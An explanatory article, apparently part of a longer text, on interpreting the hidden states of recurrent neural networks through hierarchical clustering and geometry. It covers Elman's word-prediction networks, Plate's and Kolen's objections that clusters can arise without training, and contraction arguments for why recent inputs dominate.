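# Reading the hidden states of recurrent networks with clustering and principal components

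## Hidden units, hidden states and the space they form

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one item at a time and carries a list of numbers forward from each step to the next. This list is the network's only memory of earlier items. Training adjusts the network's connection weights until its outputs are good, and nobody decides in advance what any number in the list will stand for. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to find out what a trained network has learned by recording these lists and analysing them statistically. Two of the earliest methods, both still in use, treat each list as a point in a space. Hierarchical clustering sorts the points into groups within groups, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which they differ most. Understanding either method takes some elementary geometry.

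### The update and the readout

The numbers in the list belong to the hidden units, which are the units of the network that are neither inputs nor outputs. Each hidden unit has an activation, a single number, and the hidden state h(t) is the vector of all these activations at time step t. Much of the early work used a design that Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described and that the field now calls the simple recurrent network, or SRN. At each step it computes

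h(t) = g(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

where x(t) is the current input vector and h(t−1) is the hidden state from the step before. The matrices W and U hold the weights on the old state and on the input, b adds one constant per hidden unit, and g squashes each entry separately. Elman's g was the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), whose values lie between 0 and 1; many later networks use the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1. A second set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden state into the output: y(t) = V h(t) + c, often with a further function that converts the result into probabilities.

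A network with two hidden units and one input can show how the hidden state carries memory. Let W have the rows (2, −2) and (0, 2), let U be (1, −1), set b to zero, and start from the state (0.5, 0.5). If the first input is 1, the first hidden unit receives 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 1, and the logistic function of 1 is 0.73. The second receives 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, which gives 0.50. A second input of 0 then takes the state from (0.73, 0.50) to (0.61, 0.73). If both inputs are 0 instead, the state ends at (0.39, 0.81). The second input is the same in both cases, so the difference between the final states comes from the first input, and the network keeps no other record of that input.

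*Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes the gated recurrent unit (GRU). At each step, a hidden unit's new activation is a weighted average of its old activation and a newly computed candidate, (1 − z) × old + z × candidate, and the network recomputes the weight z every time. A unit whose z stays near 0 can therefore hold its content for a long time, whereas an SRN overwrites every unit at every step.

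The difference hardly matters for recording. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, write every such network as h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)) with a linear readout, and one can save h(t) whatever F is. However, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older gated design, has a separate memory cell for each unit alongside its activation, so a complete record of its state has to include both.

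### Training by next-item prediction

Many of the networks in this literature learned by predicting the next item in a sequence. The network reads item t and outputs a prediction of item t+1. The training algorithm, backpropagation, compares the prediction with the actual item and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody has to label the data, because the next item is the correct answer. Elman (1991) already called this "self-supervised learning" in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*.

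Prediction is a useful task for studying memory because the next item often depends on more than the current one. Elman's smallest 1990 experiment used a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it (1 if they differ, 0 if they match) and the rest were random. After a network with two hidden units had gone through the stream 600 times, its error dropped at every third bit, the only predictable ones, and stayed high elsewhere. Predicting these bits requires the hidden state to preserve the previous bit until the current one arrives. The individual outputs also showed that the network applied the exclusive-or rule at every step, including those where the rule is right only by chance.

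Later in the same paper, Elman gave each of 29 words its own 31-entry vector with a single 1 in it, so nothing in the input marks two words as both being nouns. If the hidden states for nouns resemble one another, as they did in his well-known tree of words, the resemblance has to come from the contexts in which the words appear. Since the next word is rarely certain, the best output such a network can give is a set of probabilities over possible next words.

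### States as points, sequences as trajectories

A hidden state with k entries is a point in a k-dimensional space with one axis per hidden unit. Elman (1995) uses "state space" in this sense in *Language as a dynamical system*. The point moves as the network processes a sequence, and the points it visits, in order, form a trajectory. In the two-unit example above, the inputs 1 and 0 produce the trajectory (0.5, 0.5), (0.73, 0.50), (0.61, 0.73). The state of an SRN jumps from point to point, so the lines joining the points in published plots are only a visual aid.

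Elman took from Wiles and Bloesch the idea that an input word acts as an operator that moves the hidden state from one point to another. On this view, calling the resulting point the network's representation of the word is a little misleading, because it results from processing the word in a particular context. The same word after a different beginning leads to a slightly different point.

When a network has very few hidden units, one can plot its state space directly. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* fits networks, often with just one to four units, to the choices of animals and people in reward-learning tasks, then plots how the state evolves after each reward. Most networks have too many units for this. The network Elman trained on sentences with relative clauses had 70 hidden units, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov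 Models* (2025) studies networks with 150, plotting their trajectories on the first two or three principal components.

Plotting 70 units one by one would not help much either, because the information usually does not sit in single units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes two schemes. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Training does little to favor the local scheme in a recurrent network. Both W and the readout take weighted sums over all the hidden units, so the network can use a quantity that raises some units and lowers others about as easily as one encoded in a single unit. When quantities are distributed this way, a single unit's activation mixes several of them,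 and they cannot be separated by looking at that unit alone.

Single units can sometimes be read on their own, though. The squashing function g acts on each unit separately, which gives the individual axes some special status that other directions lack. The two hidden units in Elman's exclusive-or network were very easy to read. One was highly active when the input bits repeated and the other when they alternated. Neuroscientists also disagree about how readable single neurons are. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports that in most cases a verbal description of visual features can express what a single neuron in monkey visual cortex responds to. The paper takes this as evidence that readable neurons are more common than many had assumed, but it does not settle the wider dispute.

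### The activation matrix

Clustering, principal component analysis and most of their successors start from the same matrix of hidden states. After training, the researcher freezes the weights, runs sequences through the network and stores the hidden state after every time step as one row of a matrix H. With T time steps and k hidden units, H has T rows and k columns, and each column is the history of one unit. Elman's network, which had a 29-word vocabulary, yielded more than 27,000 rows of 150 numbers; he ignored the predictions it made during this pass. It helps to keep a list of labels for the rows (the current word, its position, the sentence it came from), because the results can't be interpreted without them, even though the methods can run without them.

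Some decisions at this stage affect the later analysis. A frequent word contributes many rows, so it weighs heavily in any average. The analyst must also decide whether to reset the hidden state between sequences. Elman ran his sentences together without a break, so the state at the first word of a sentence still depended on the previous sentence, which was effectively noise in that data.

A matrix with four time steps and two hidden units is enough for the definitions that follow:

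```
         unit 1   unit 2
t = 1     0.2      0.1
t = 2     0.4      0.5
t = 3     0.6      0.5
t = 4     0.8      0.9
```

### Distance, angle and variance

**Distance.** The Euclidean distance between two states is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The states at t = 1 and t = 4 differ by 0.6 on one unit and 0.8 on the other, so their distance is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Distance matters because the same weights act on every state, and nearby states tend to have similar effects. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas is similar, the weight changes partly carry over to gorillas. How close two states must be to have similar effects depends on the weights, since large weights can turn a small distance into a large difference in output. Distance can also be measured along a curved surface.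 Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare a flat sheet with the same sheet rolled up. Rolling the sheet changes straight-line distances but not distances along the surface.

The **dot product** of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the states at t = 1 and t = 4, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.25. Each output of the readout is the dot product of the hidden state with one row of V, plus a constant. If that row is (1, −1) and the constant is zero, the four states give outputs of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. The states at t = 1 and t = 3 produce the same output even though they are 0.57 apart, much farther than the states at t = 2 and t = 3, which are 0.2 apart and produce opposite outputs.

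**Angle.** Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them. The states at t = 1 and t = 4 have lengths of about 0.22 and 1.20, so the cosine is 0.93 and the angle is about 22 degrees. Elman used the cosine to score his word network because it depends only on the vectors' proportions, not their lengths. The mean cosine between the network's outputs and the true probabilities of the next word was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

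Moving the origin changes the angles between states but not the distances. The average of the four states is (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it from every row, as many analyses do, changes the states at t = 1 and t = 4 to (−0.3, −0.4) and (0.3, 0.4). They are still 1 apart, but the angle between them has gone from 22 degrees to 180.

**Orthogonality.** Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. For example, (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are orthogonal because −2 + 2 = 0, while (1, 0) and (1, 1) are oblique because they meet at 45 degrees. Moving a state by (−1, 2) doesn't change its dot product with (2, 1), but moving it by (1, 1) raises its dot product with (1, 0) by 1. So when two directions are oblique, moving a state along one also changes its measurement along the other.

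**Variance and covariance.** The variance of a unit is the average squared deviation from its mean. Unit 1 deviates by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so its variance is 0.20/4 = 0.05. Unit 2 deviates by −0.4, 0, 0 and 0.4, so its variance is 0.08. (Statistical software often divides by one less than the number of rows.) The covariance of two units is the average product of their deviations, which here is (0.12 + 0 + 0 + 0.12)/4 = 0.06. It is positive because the two units rise and fall together.

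We can also compute variance along a direction that combines the units. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and its dot products with the rows after subtracting the mean are −0.5, −0.06, 0.06 and 0.5. Their variance is 0.127. The variances of the two units add up to 0.13, so nearly all the variation in this matrix lies along this one direction.

### Which states are alike, how they vary, and how they move

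Researchers can use an activation matrix to study three different questions: which states are alike, along which directions the states vary, and how the state moves from one step to the next. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Shuffling the rows of H destroys the trajectory but leaves every distance, variance and covariance unchanged, because none of them depends on the order of the rows. The question of movement therefore has little to do with the other two. Elman noted in 1990 that his own clustering loses the temporal relation between states. A researcher can draw the trajectory afterwards on axes found from variance, but time order plays no part in choosing those axes.

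The variance of hidden states along a direction also doesn't show whether they form groups. Four states at −1, −1, 1 and 1 on a line form two tight groups, and four at −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 are evenly spaced, but the variance is 1 in both cases (to two decimals). Conversely, if four groups of states lie at the corners of a rectangle, a clustering will yield four groups, perhaps in two pairs, but it won't show that the same displacement separates the members of each pair.

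Experiments on trained networks support this. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to keep reporting the latest pulse on each. When the researchers compared networks by how well a linear map could align their hidden states, the networks grouped by architecture, and a trained and an untrained network of one architecture could be more alike than two trained networks of different architectures. When they instead compared the states where the networks settle and the routes between those states, they found that networks of different architectures had converged on much the same arrangement, with one resting state for each of the eight combinations they had to remember.

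In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) examined the opposite case, using three noisy systems that move by different rules. One falls into either of two resting states, one can rest anywhere along a line, and one always returns to a single point. The researchers tuned the inputs until the systems' average trajectories were indistinguishable. Comparing the shapes of those averages then did little to separate the systems, while comparing their fitted dynamics sorted them almost perfectly. The test somewhat favoured the dynamical method because it used the individual noisy runs, while the geometric method had only the averages.

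*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) argues that a network's resting states and its behaviour near them are not enough to determine the shape of the full set of states it visits while its input keeps changing.

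## Hierarchical clustering of hidden states

Hierarchical clustering groups similar hidden states into a tree. It starts with each state in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left, recording each merge in the tree. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance. The algorithm uses no labels, but the branches can still match categories such as nouns and verbs. Whether such a match shows that the network has learned those categories depends on how the analyst prepared the states and on a choice within the algorithm.

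### The algorithm

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of points, typically the Euclidean distance. With n points there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Put each point in a group of its own.
3. Merge the two closest groups and write down the distance at which they merged.
4. Compute the distance from the new group to every other group, then go back to step 3 until one group is left.

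Step 4 requires a linkage rule, which defines the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the distance between the two closest members, one from each group. Complete linkage uses the distance between the two farthest members, one from each group. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group. Under any of these rules, joining n points into one group takes n − 1 merges, and the algorithm never undoes a merge, even if it later looks like a mistake.

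In the resulting tree, the points are the leaves, and each merge is a join drawn at a height equal to the merge distance. The tree relates two points through the join where their branches first meet. The order of the leaves along the edge of the plot means little, because swapping the two branches at any join doesn't change the tree. To get groups, the analyst cuts the tree at some height, and each branch the cut crosses becomes a group. A cut just below the last merge yields two groups whatever the data look like.

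Take five points on a line at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6. The gaps between neighbors are 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so the points have no evident groups. The merges go as follows:

| Merge | Single linkage | Complete linkage | Average linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 with 1, at 1.0 | 0 with 1, at 1.0 | 0 with 1, at 1.0 |
| 2 | {0, 1} with 2.1, at 1.1 | 2.1 with 3.3, at 1.2 | 2.1 with 3.3, at 1.2 |
| 3 | {0, 1, 2.1} with 3.3, at 1.2 | {2.1, 3.3} with 4.6, at 2.5 | {2.1, 3.3} with 4.6, at 1.9 |
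| 4 | {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3} with 4.6, at 1.3 | {0, 1} with {2.1, 3.3, 4.6}, at 4.6 | {0, 1} with {2.1, 3.3, 4.6}, at 2.8 |

Single and complete linkage first differ at the second merge. Under single linkage, the group {0, 1} is 1.1 away from the point at 2.1, measured from 1. Under complete linkage, it is 2.1 away, measured from 0, so the points at 2.1 and 3.3 merge first. When each tree is cut into two groups, single linkage isolates 4.6, while complete linkage separates {0, 1} from the other points.

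The complete-linkage groups are also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the second point moves from 1 to 1.1, the point at 2.1 joins the other group, and the groups become {0, 1.1, 2.1} and {3.3, 4.6}.

The points 0, 0.2, 0.5, 5 and 5.4 plainly form two groups, and all three linkage rules find them. Every merge except the last happens at a height of 0.5 or less, and the last happens at 4.5 or more. A long gap like this is some evidence of real groups, and so is agreement between linkage rules. But a gap under complete linkage alone is weak evidence. In the evenly spread example, the last two complete-linkage merges happen at 2.5 and 4.6, which could suggest two groups to someone who hadn't seen the points. The single-linkage heights for the same points rise only from 1.0 to 1.3.

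A weakness of single linkage is that it can put points that are very far apart in the same cluster if a chain of closely spaced points connects them. This matters for hidden states because a network that tracks a gradually changing quantity may spread its states along a curve. Single linkage would tend to keep the curve in one cluster, while complete linkage would split it into compact segments that could look like categories.

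### From NETtalk to a tree of words

An early example of clustering comes from NETtalk, a network without recurrence that reads seven letters at a time and outputs the speech sound for the middle one. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) averaged the activations of its 80 hidden units for each of 79 letter-sound pairs, then clustered the averages with complete linkage. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Vowels then divided by letter, while consonants grouped more by sound. Three networks with different random starting weights ended up with completely different weights but much the same tree, even though the researchers could not match individual units across networks. The training targets helped produce these groupings, since they described each sound by features such as "voiced" and "nasal", which gave similar sounds similar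 targets.

Elman's 1990 experiment with words gave no such help, because the vectors with a single 1 served as targets as well as inputs. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words by filling in 15 templates from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. The templates included a human, a verb of eating and a food ("girl eat bread"), and an aggressive creature, a verb of destruction and something fragile ("dragon smash plate"). The sentences were joined into a stream of about 27,000 words. An SRN with 150 hidden units went through the stream six times, predicting the next word at every step.

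Nobody could predict the exact next word, so Elman compared the network's predictions with an estimate of how likely each next word was. For each position in a sentence, he collected all the sentences that were identical up to that point and counted how they continued. Measured against these probabilities, the trained network's error was 0.053, and the mean cosine was the 0.916 mentioned earlier. Measured against the words that actually came next, its error was 0.88, compared with 1.0 for a network with all its outputs switched off.

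After recording the hidden states, Elman averaged all those that followed each word, in whatever context it occurred. This left 29 vectors of 150 numbers, one per word, which he clustered. He later specified that the distances were Euclidean, but he did not name the linkage rule. The main branches of the tree were these:

```
verbs
    object always required
    object optional
    never an object
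nouns
    animate
        human            man, woman, boy, girl
        large animals    lion, dragon, monster
        small animals    cat, dog, mouse
    inanimate
        breakable        plate, glass
        food             bread, cookie, sandwich
        other            car, book, rock
```

These clusters are close to the classes that Elman had built into the sentence generator. He labelled the branches himself, and the network had no access to the meanings behind the labels. Jay McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Lions and dragons formed a group because the templates let both eat people and smash plates, not because of their size. Elman also described the hierarchy as "soft". Nouns lay very far from verbs, but he added in his 1995 chapter that the foods were not very far from the group with the car, the book and the rock.

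Elman then tested the network on a word it had never received, "zog". Without training the network further, he ran a new set of 10,000 sentences through it in which "zog" replaced "man" everywhere. In the new tree, "zog" stood in the same relation to the other words as "man" had before. Elman argued that this happened because the network predicts "man" or something very much like it in certain contexts, and he suggested that people may guess the meanings of new words from similar cues.

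Elman also looked inside the branches for single words by clustering the hidden states for some of the occurrences, or tokens, of "boy" and "girl". The two subtrees had a similar organization. With some exceptions, tokens at the beginning of a sentence grouped together, and so did tokens at the end. The tokens at the end grouped further according to the words before them. The finer grouping of tokens at the beginning had no useful basis, because the words before them belonged to an unrelated sentence.

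Elman saw this as an answer to the long-standing problem of how neural networks could represent both a word and its particular uses. Traditional symbolic programs do this by attaching an index to each occurrence. In his network, the general region of the state space corresponded to the word (the type), and the exact position within it corresponded to the particular use (the token). He also proposed that two tokens of one name are related in space in the same way as the corresponding tokens of another name. The subtrees fit this proposal but can't confirm it, because clustering doesn't show whether the displacement between one pair of tokens is the same as the displacement between the other.

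### Plate's objection to averaging

Averaging made the tree small enough to print, but it also opened the result to an objection that Elman reported in a footnote. Tony Plate had pointed out to him that a hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and that words of the same category tend to follow the same words. The average hidden states for words in the same category would therefore be similar even if the network had learned nothing.

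The update equation shows why. Leave out the squashing function, and the state after a word w is

W h + u + b

where h is the state before the word and u is the column of U that belongs to w. Averaging over all the occurrences of w replaces h with m, the average state before that word. Now suppose that "man" and "woman" follow the same words equally often. They then have the same m, and their averages differ only by the difference between their input weights, u(man) − u(woman). The averages for "man" and "eat" differ by u(man) − u(eat) and also by W times the difference between their typical preceding states. If the weights are random, this additional term makes the distance larger on average. Nouns would then tend to lie nearer to other nouns than to verbs before any training. Putting the squashing function back changes the numbers, but the effect does not depend on leaving it out.

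Plate proposed clustering the individual tokens to check whether each was closer to other tokens of its own word than to tokens of other words. Elman did this for all of the roughly 27,000 states, which required about 375 million pairwise distances instead of 406. The tree was too large to print, but Elman reported that, judging from the numerical results, it would be identical to the published one except that each word's branch continued into its separate tokens. No token of any word appeared in another word's branch.

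Elman's check shows that each word's states form a group of their own, and that the categories are visible in a tree made from states the network actually visited. If the tokens of "man" had instead been scattered across the state space, or mixed with those of "eat", their average would have described none of them well.

Elman's tree does not show that training produced the categories. Every token of "man" receives the same input weights, so if those weights are strong compared with the recurrent ones, the tokens of "man" will lie together in an untrained network too. The higher branches are also open to doubt. For any two groups of points, the average squared distance between them equals the squared distance between their means plus the variance within each group. Once the tokens of each word have merged, a linkage rule based on average distances therefore comes close to comparing the word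 means again, which is where Plate saw the problem. How far this applies to Elman's tree depends on the linkage rule he used. A more direct check is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, whose states can also form clusters.

Elman's templates give another reason to think that preceding words shaped the tree. Verbs like "sleep" that never take an object occur only at the end of a sentence, as do the foods and the breakable objects. After "sleep", "bread" or "glass", the next word is always the first word of an unrelated sentence, so the best prediction is the same in all three cases. The task therefore doesn't require the network to distinguish these words after reading them, but the tree still groups "sleep" with the verbs, "bread" with the foods and "glass" with the breakables. These distinctions most likely come from the preceding words, since "sleep" follows a human noun, "bread"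 follows "eat", and "glass" follows a verb of destruction.

The result with "zog" supports the same conclusion. Elman had left two spare entries in the input vectors for later simulations, and "zog" probably used one of them. Backpropagation doesn't change the weights from an input that is always zero, so the weights for "zog" would still have had their random starting values. Its average state could then match that of "man" only through the contexts in which it appeared. This does show that the trained network's states already carried enough information about the context to place an unfamiliar word among the human nouns. But Plate had warned that a word could take its place in the tree from its contexts, without the network learning anything about the word itself.

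Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the 29-word task with a grammar borrowed from Elman and 150 hidden units. Their network predicted less well than Elman's, with an error of 0.2 against the true probabilities. They suggested this might be because they used one input unit per word, though Elman's vectors also had a single active entry for each word. When they averaged the hidden states by current word, as Elman had, the tree was worse than his because it separated nouns from verbs poorly and confused some of the classes within each.

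Chater and Conkey then averaged the hidden states by the word that the network had to predict next. The tree improved considerably, with nouns apart from verbs and the different kinds of noun well separated. They found this measure more attractive because the hidden state has to hold whatever is relevant to the prediction. But Plate's objection applies even more strongly here, because the network computes the state before the next word arrives, so that word can't have affected it. If "man" and "woman" occur in the same contexts, the states before them will have almost the same average in any network whose states depend on context at all, trained or not. Clustering the change in hidden state that each word caused gave a tree of similar quality.

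Finally, Chater and Conkey ran the clustering without the network. For each of the 29 words, they calculated from the corpus how often every other word came next, and they clustered those probabilities. The result was very similar to the tree from the network's states averaged by current word, including its weaknesses. One reason for the weaknesses may be that a verb like "sleep" and a noun like "bread" have the same successors in Elman's templates. Corpus statistics corresponding to their other two ways of averaging also gave trees similar to the network's. They concluded that the clusters are implicit in the statistics of the sequences and that the network samples those statistics successfully.

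Averaging hidden states by current word does not guarantee clean categories, since it failed to produce them in another network trained on much the same task. Elman's better tree must therefore depend partly on his particular network, perhaps on its more accurate predictions. But anyone can get such a tree by counting words, so it can't be strong evidence of what a network has done with those words. The accuracy of his network's predictions is better evidence that it had learned regularities of word order, because it had to give different predictions after different kinds of words. That accuracy doesn't show that the readout uses the distinctions between the groups in the tree.

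### What a tree leaves out

Elman soon came to see clustering as too limited. In his 1991 paper he still called it very good for showing which states are similar, but wrote that it gives "only an indirect picture of the representational space". The five points on a line illustrate this. In the complete-linkage tree, the points at 1 and 2.1 are just 1.1 apart but meet only at the top, at a height of 4.6. The points at 2.1 and 3.3 are slightly farther apart, yet they meet at a height of 1.2. Such distortions are hard to avoid because a tree of 29 words has only 28 joins to represent 406 distances.

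The other limit is the loss of time order, which Elman noted in 1990. Some states matter less for what they resemble than for which states can follow them, and he thought much of a network's grammatical knowledge might lie in the movements between states. He gave the example of "The boy broke the window", "The rock broke the window" and "The window broke". "Window" is a noun in all three sentences but the subject only in the last. A tree of word averages has one leaf for "window", so it can't show this difference. A tree of all the tokens could separate the subjects from the objects, but it still wouldn't show how the network got from "the" to "window" to "broke". For the 1991 network, which had to handle relative clauses, Elman therefore plotted the states in sequence along their principal components.

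## When clusters reflect the task and when they do not

It is easier to judge whether a tree of hidden states has the right groups when the task has a known, finite set of situations to keep apart. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, used a task of this kind. Their strings came from a small grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used in experiments on implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern without hearing the rule. It has six nodes, and each move from one node to another (or back to the same one) produces a letter:

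```
node 0 (start)    T → 1    P → 2
node 1            S → 1    X → 3
node 2            T → 2    V → 4
node 3            X → 2    S → 5
node 4            P → 3    V → 5
node 5            end of string
```

Each letter appears at two places in the grammar, so the current letter is not enough to predict the next one. In TXXVV, the first X leads to node 3, where X or S can follow, and the second leads to node 2, where T or V can follow. Perfect prediction requires knowing the current node and nothing else about the string so far.

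The SRN had three hidden units and was trained on 60,000 strings averaging seven letters. To test it, the researchers generated 70,000 random strings and counted each as accepted if the network had predicted every letter, and then the end, with an output above 0.3. The network accepted the 0.3% that were grammatical and rejected all the others. It also predicted correctly throughout grammatical strings of more than 100 letters.

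The main groups in the tree of hidden states matched the nodes of the grammar. For example, all the states at node 5 fell into one cluster, whether the last letter had been V or S. That cluster contained smaller groups for strings ending in VV, PS and XS. An ordinary finite-state machine would be in the same state after all of these strings, but the network's hidden states still varied with the path taken to the node.

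Hidden states can carry traces of earlier letters that help a network predict the next one. In *Graded State Machines* (1991), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 strings of at most eight letters. Because of this limit, the same node of the grammar can allow different next letters. After TSSXXV the next letter can be P or V, but after TSSSXXV only V leaves room to finish. The network's output for P was 0.54 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so it had used a difference of one S from several steps earlier. But its states at the end of a string also divided by path, although the prediction there is always the same. A subgroup in a cluster tree may therefore reflect a difference that has no effect on the output.

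A one-to-one match between clusters and nodes was unusual. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on the original task, only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split according to the letter that had led there, yet the network still recognised the grammar perfectly. Networks with three hidden units occasionally gave nearly identical states to nodes 1 and 3, which both allow S or X next, and so could not tell the first X in a string from the second.

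### Clusters in a network with random weights

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also clustered the states of an untrained network, using 12 strings from a simplified version of the grammar. The states already formed one group per letter, with subgroups for the letters before it. They took this as a sign that feeding the old state back into the network naturally preserves some information about the path.

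Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, drew a much more damaging conclusion from an untrained network. He gave it two hidden units and drew its weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As in any SRN, the matrix W was the same for every letter, and each letter added its own vector. Kolen ran all the Reber strings of up to eight letters through this network and plotted the states for each node separately. The states clustered well, and a tree grouped them by the last two letters.

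In the Reber grammar, the last two letters determine the node. For instance, an S after T or S leads to node 1, while an S after X or P leads to node 5. If the states group by the last two letters, each group therefore belongs to a single node, even if the network has learned nothing. Kolen described the most cited "discovery" of recurrent network training as "a property independent of its training".

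Two further demonstrations supported his argument. He fed the same network random sequences of letters, most of which break the rules of the grammar, and the cloud of states looked much like the one from the grammatical strings, so a flat boundary in the state space would have had trouble separating the two. He also tried a second-order network, in which each letter has its own matrix as well as its own added vector. The clumps varied more in shape, but the states still grouped by the last letter, then by the one before it, and so on.

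### Why recent inputs dominate

This is because the update usually brings states closer together. If two hidden states, h and h′, receive the same input, then the input and the constant b add the same amount to both updates, so the signals to the hidden units differ by W(h − h′). The norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector, so this difference is at most ‖W‖ times as long as h − h′.

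Next comes the squashing function. The slope of the logistic function is g(1 − g), which is largest at g = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Two signals that differ by some amount therefore give activations that differ by at most a quarter of it. Putting the two steps together,

distance after the update ≤ (‖W‖ / 4) × distance before the update

If ‖W‖ is below 4, the update is a contraction, and it multiplies every distance by at most c = ‖W‖/4, which is less than 1. (The hyperbolic tangent has a maximum slope of 1, so for networks that use it this argument needs ‖W‖ below 1.)

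Two histories may differ at first but share their last k symbols. Just before the shared symbols, the two states are at most D apart, where D is the diameter of the state space. Each shared symbol multiplies the distance by at most c, so the final states are at most c^k × D apart. With c = 0.5 and k = 3, this bound is 0.125 × D. For two logistic units, the state space is a square with sides of length 1, so D is √2 and the bound is about 0.18. After ten shared symbols, it is about 0.001.

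The two-unit network from the earlier update example has a W with a norm of about 3.24, so c is 0.81. After a first input of 1 or 0, its two possible states are 0.33 apart. After a second input of 0 in both cases, they are 0.24 apart, or 74% of the earlier distance. Kolen's random weights almost always give a contraction too, because a two-by-two matrix of such weights has a norm above 4 in fewer than one draw in 300.

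Contraction on its own would not produce separate clusters. If every letter added the same vector, all the states would simply converge. The letters also have to send the states to different regions. Kolen explained the combination with the theory of iterated function systems, which studies what happens when one repeatedly applies contractions chosen from a fixed set. One of his examples has three symbols, each of which moves a point (x, y) in the unit square:

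```
symbol 1:   (x/2,         y/2 + 1/2)
symbol 2:   (x/2,         y/2)
symbol 3:   (x/2 + 1/2,   y/2)
```

Each rule halves all distances, so c is 0.5. After symbol 3, the point is in the lower right quarter of the square, wherever it was before. If the symbol before 3 was 2, the point is in the lower left quarter of that quarter. After the symbols 1, 2 and 3 in that order, its x is between 0.5 and 0.625 and its y is between 0.125 and 0.25. The sides of this small square are one eighth as long as those of the original square, which matches the bound for k = 3.

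The point's position therefore records the input history in reverse, with the latest symbol at the coarsest scale. In this example, the regions for different symbols touch at their edges. If a network's input weights push the regions farther apart, gaps open between them, and a clustering algorithm will find groups for the last symbol, subgroups for the last two, and so on. This argument doesn't depend on the task or the training.

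### Untrained clusters can still be useful

Clusters that exist before training can still be useful for predicting the next symbol, as Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková showed in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their reasoning starts from the same bound, which implies that histories with the same recent symbols produce nearby hidden states. In many sequences, such histories tend to have similar continuations. A Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few, relies on the same tendency.

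To measure the effect, they kept a network's state updates but discarded its readout. They divided the hidden states into up to 300 regions with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. For each region, they counted which symbols came next in the training sequence and used these frequencies to predict a test sequence. K-means places more centres where states are dense, and dense areas contain many histories that share a long ending, so predictions there automatically depend on more of the preceding symbols.

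The networks had 16 hidden units and random initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Such weights typically give W a norm of a little over 2, which makes c slightly more than 0.5. The score was the average surprise per symbol, on a scale where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is what one gets by guessing evenly among the symbols:

| Test sequence | Best Markov model | Regions, untrained network | Trained network |
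|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuations of a chaotic laser | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Nested strings | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The laser sequence consisted of 10,000 changes in a real laser's activity, each assigned one of four symbols. The untrained network already beat the best Markov model on this sequence, and training added little. Without the untrained network for comparison, a reader could easily have credited training with all of the trained network's score of 0.14.

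In the nested strings, every 1 in the first half has a matching 3 in the second half, and every 2 has a matching 4, in reverse order, as in 122443. A predictor that remembers only a fixed number of recent symbols can't match the symbols in long strings. Training closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained regions and a perfect predictor, which Tiňo and colleagues calculated would score 0.477.

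Contraction also helps explain why Chater and Conkey got much the same trees from word counts as from hidden states. If a state largely summarizes the last few words, any average of such states will mostly reflect the statistics of the sequence. In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) also drew on statistical work by Finch and Chater to reconsider the link between symbols and neural networks that Elman's cluster analyses had seemed to offer.

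### What is left for training to explain

Kolen's argument explains groups based on recent letters, but not the tree from the trained three-unit network, where the states after V and after S joined in one cluster because both led to node 5. In a random network, those states would normally lie in different main branches because their last letters differ.

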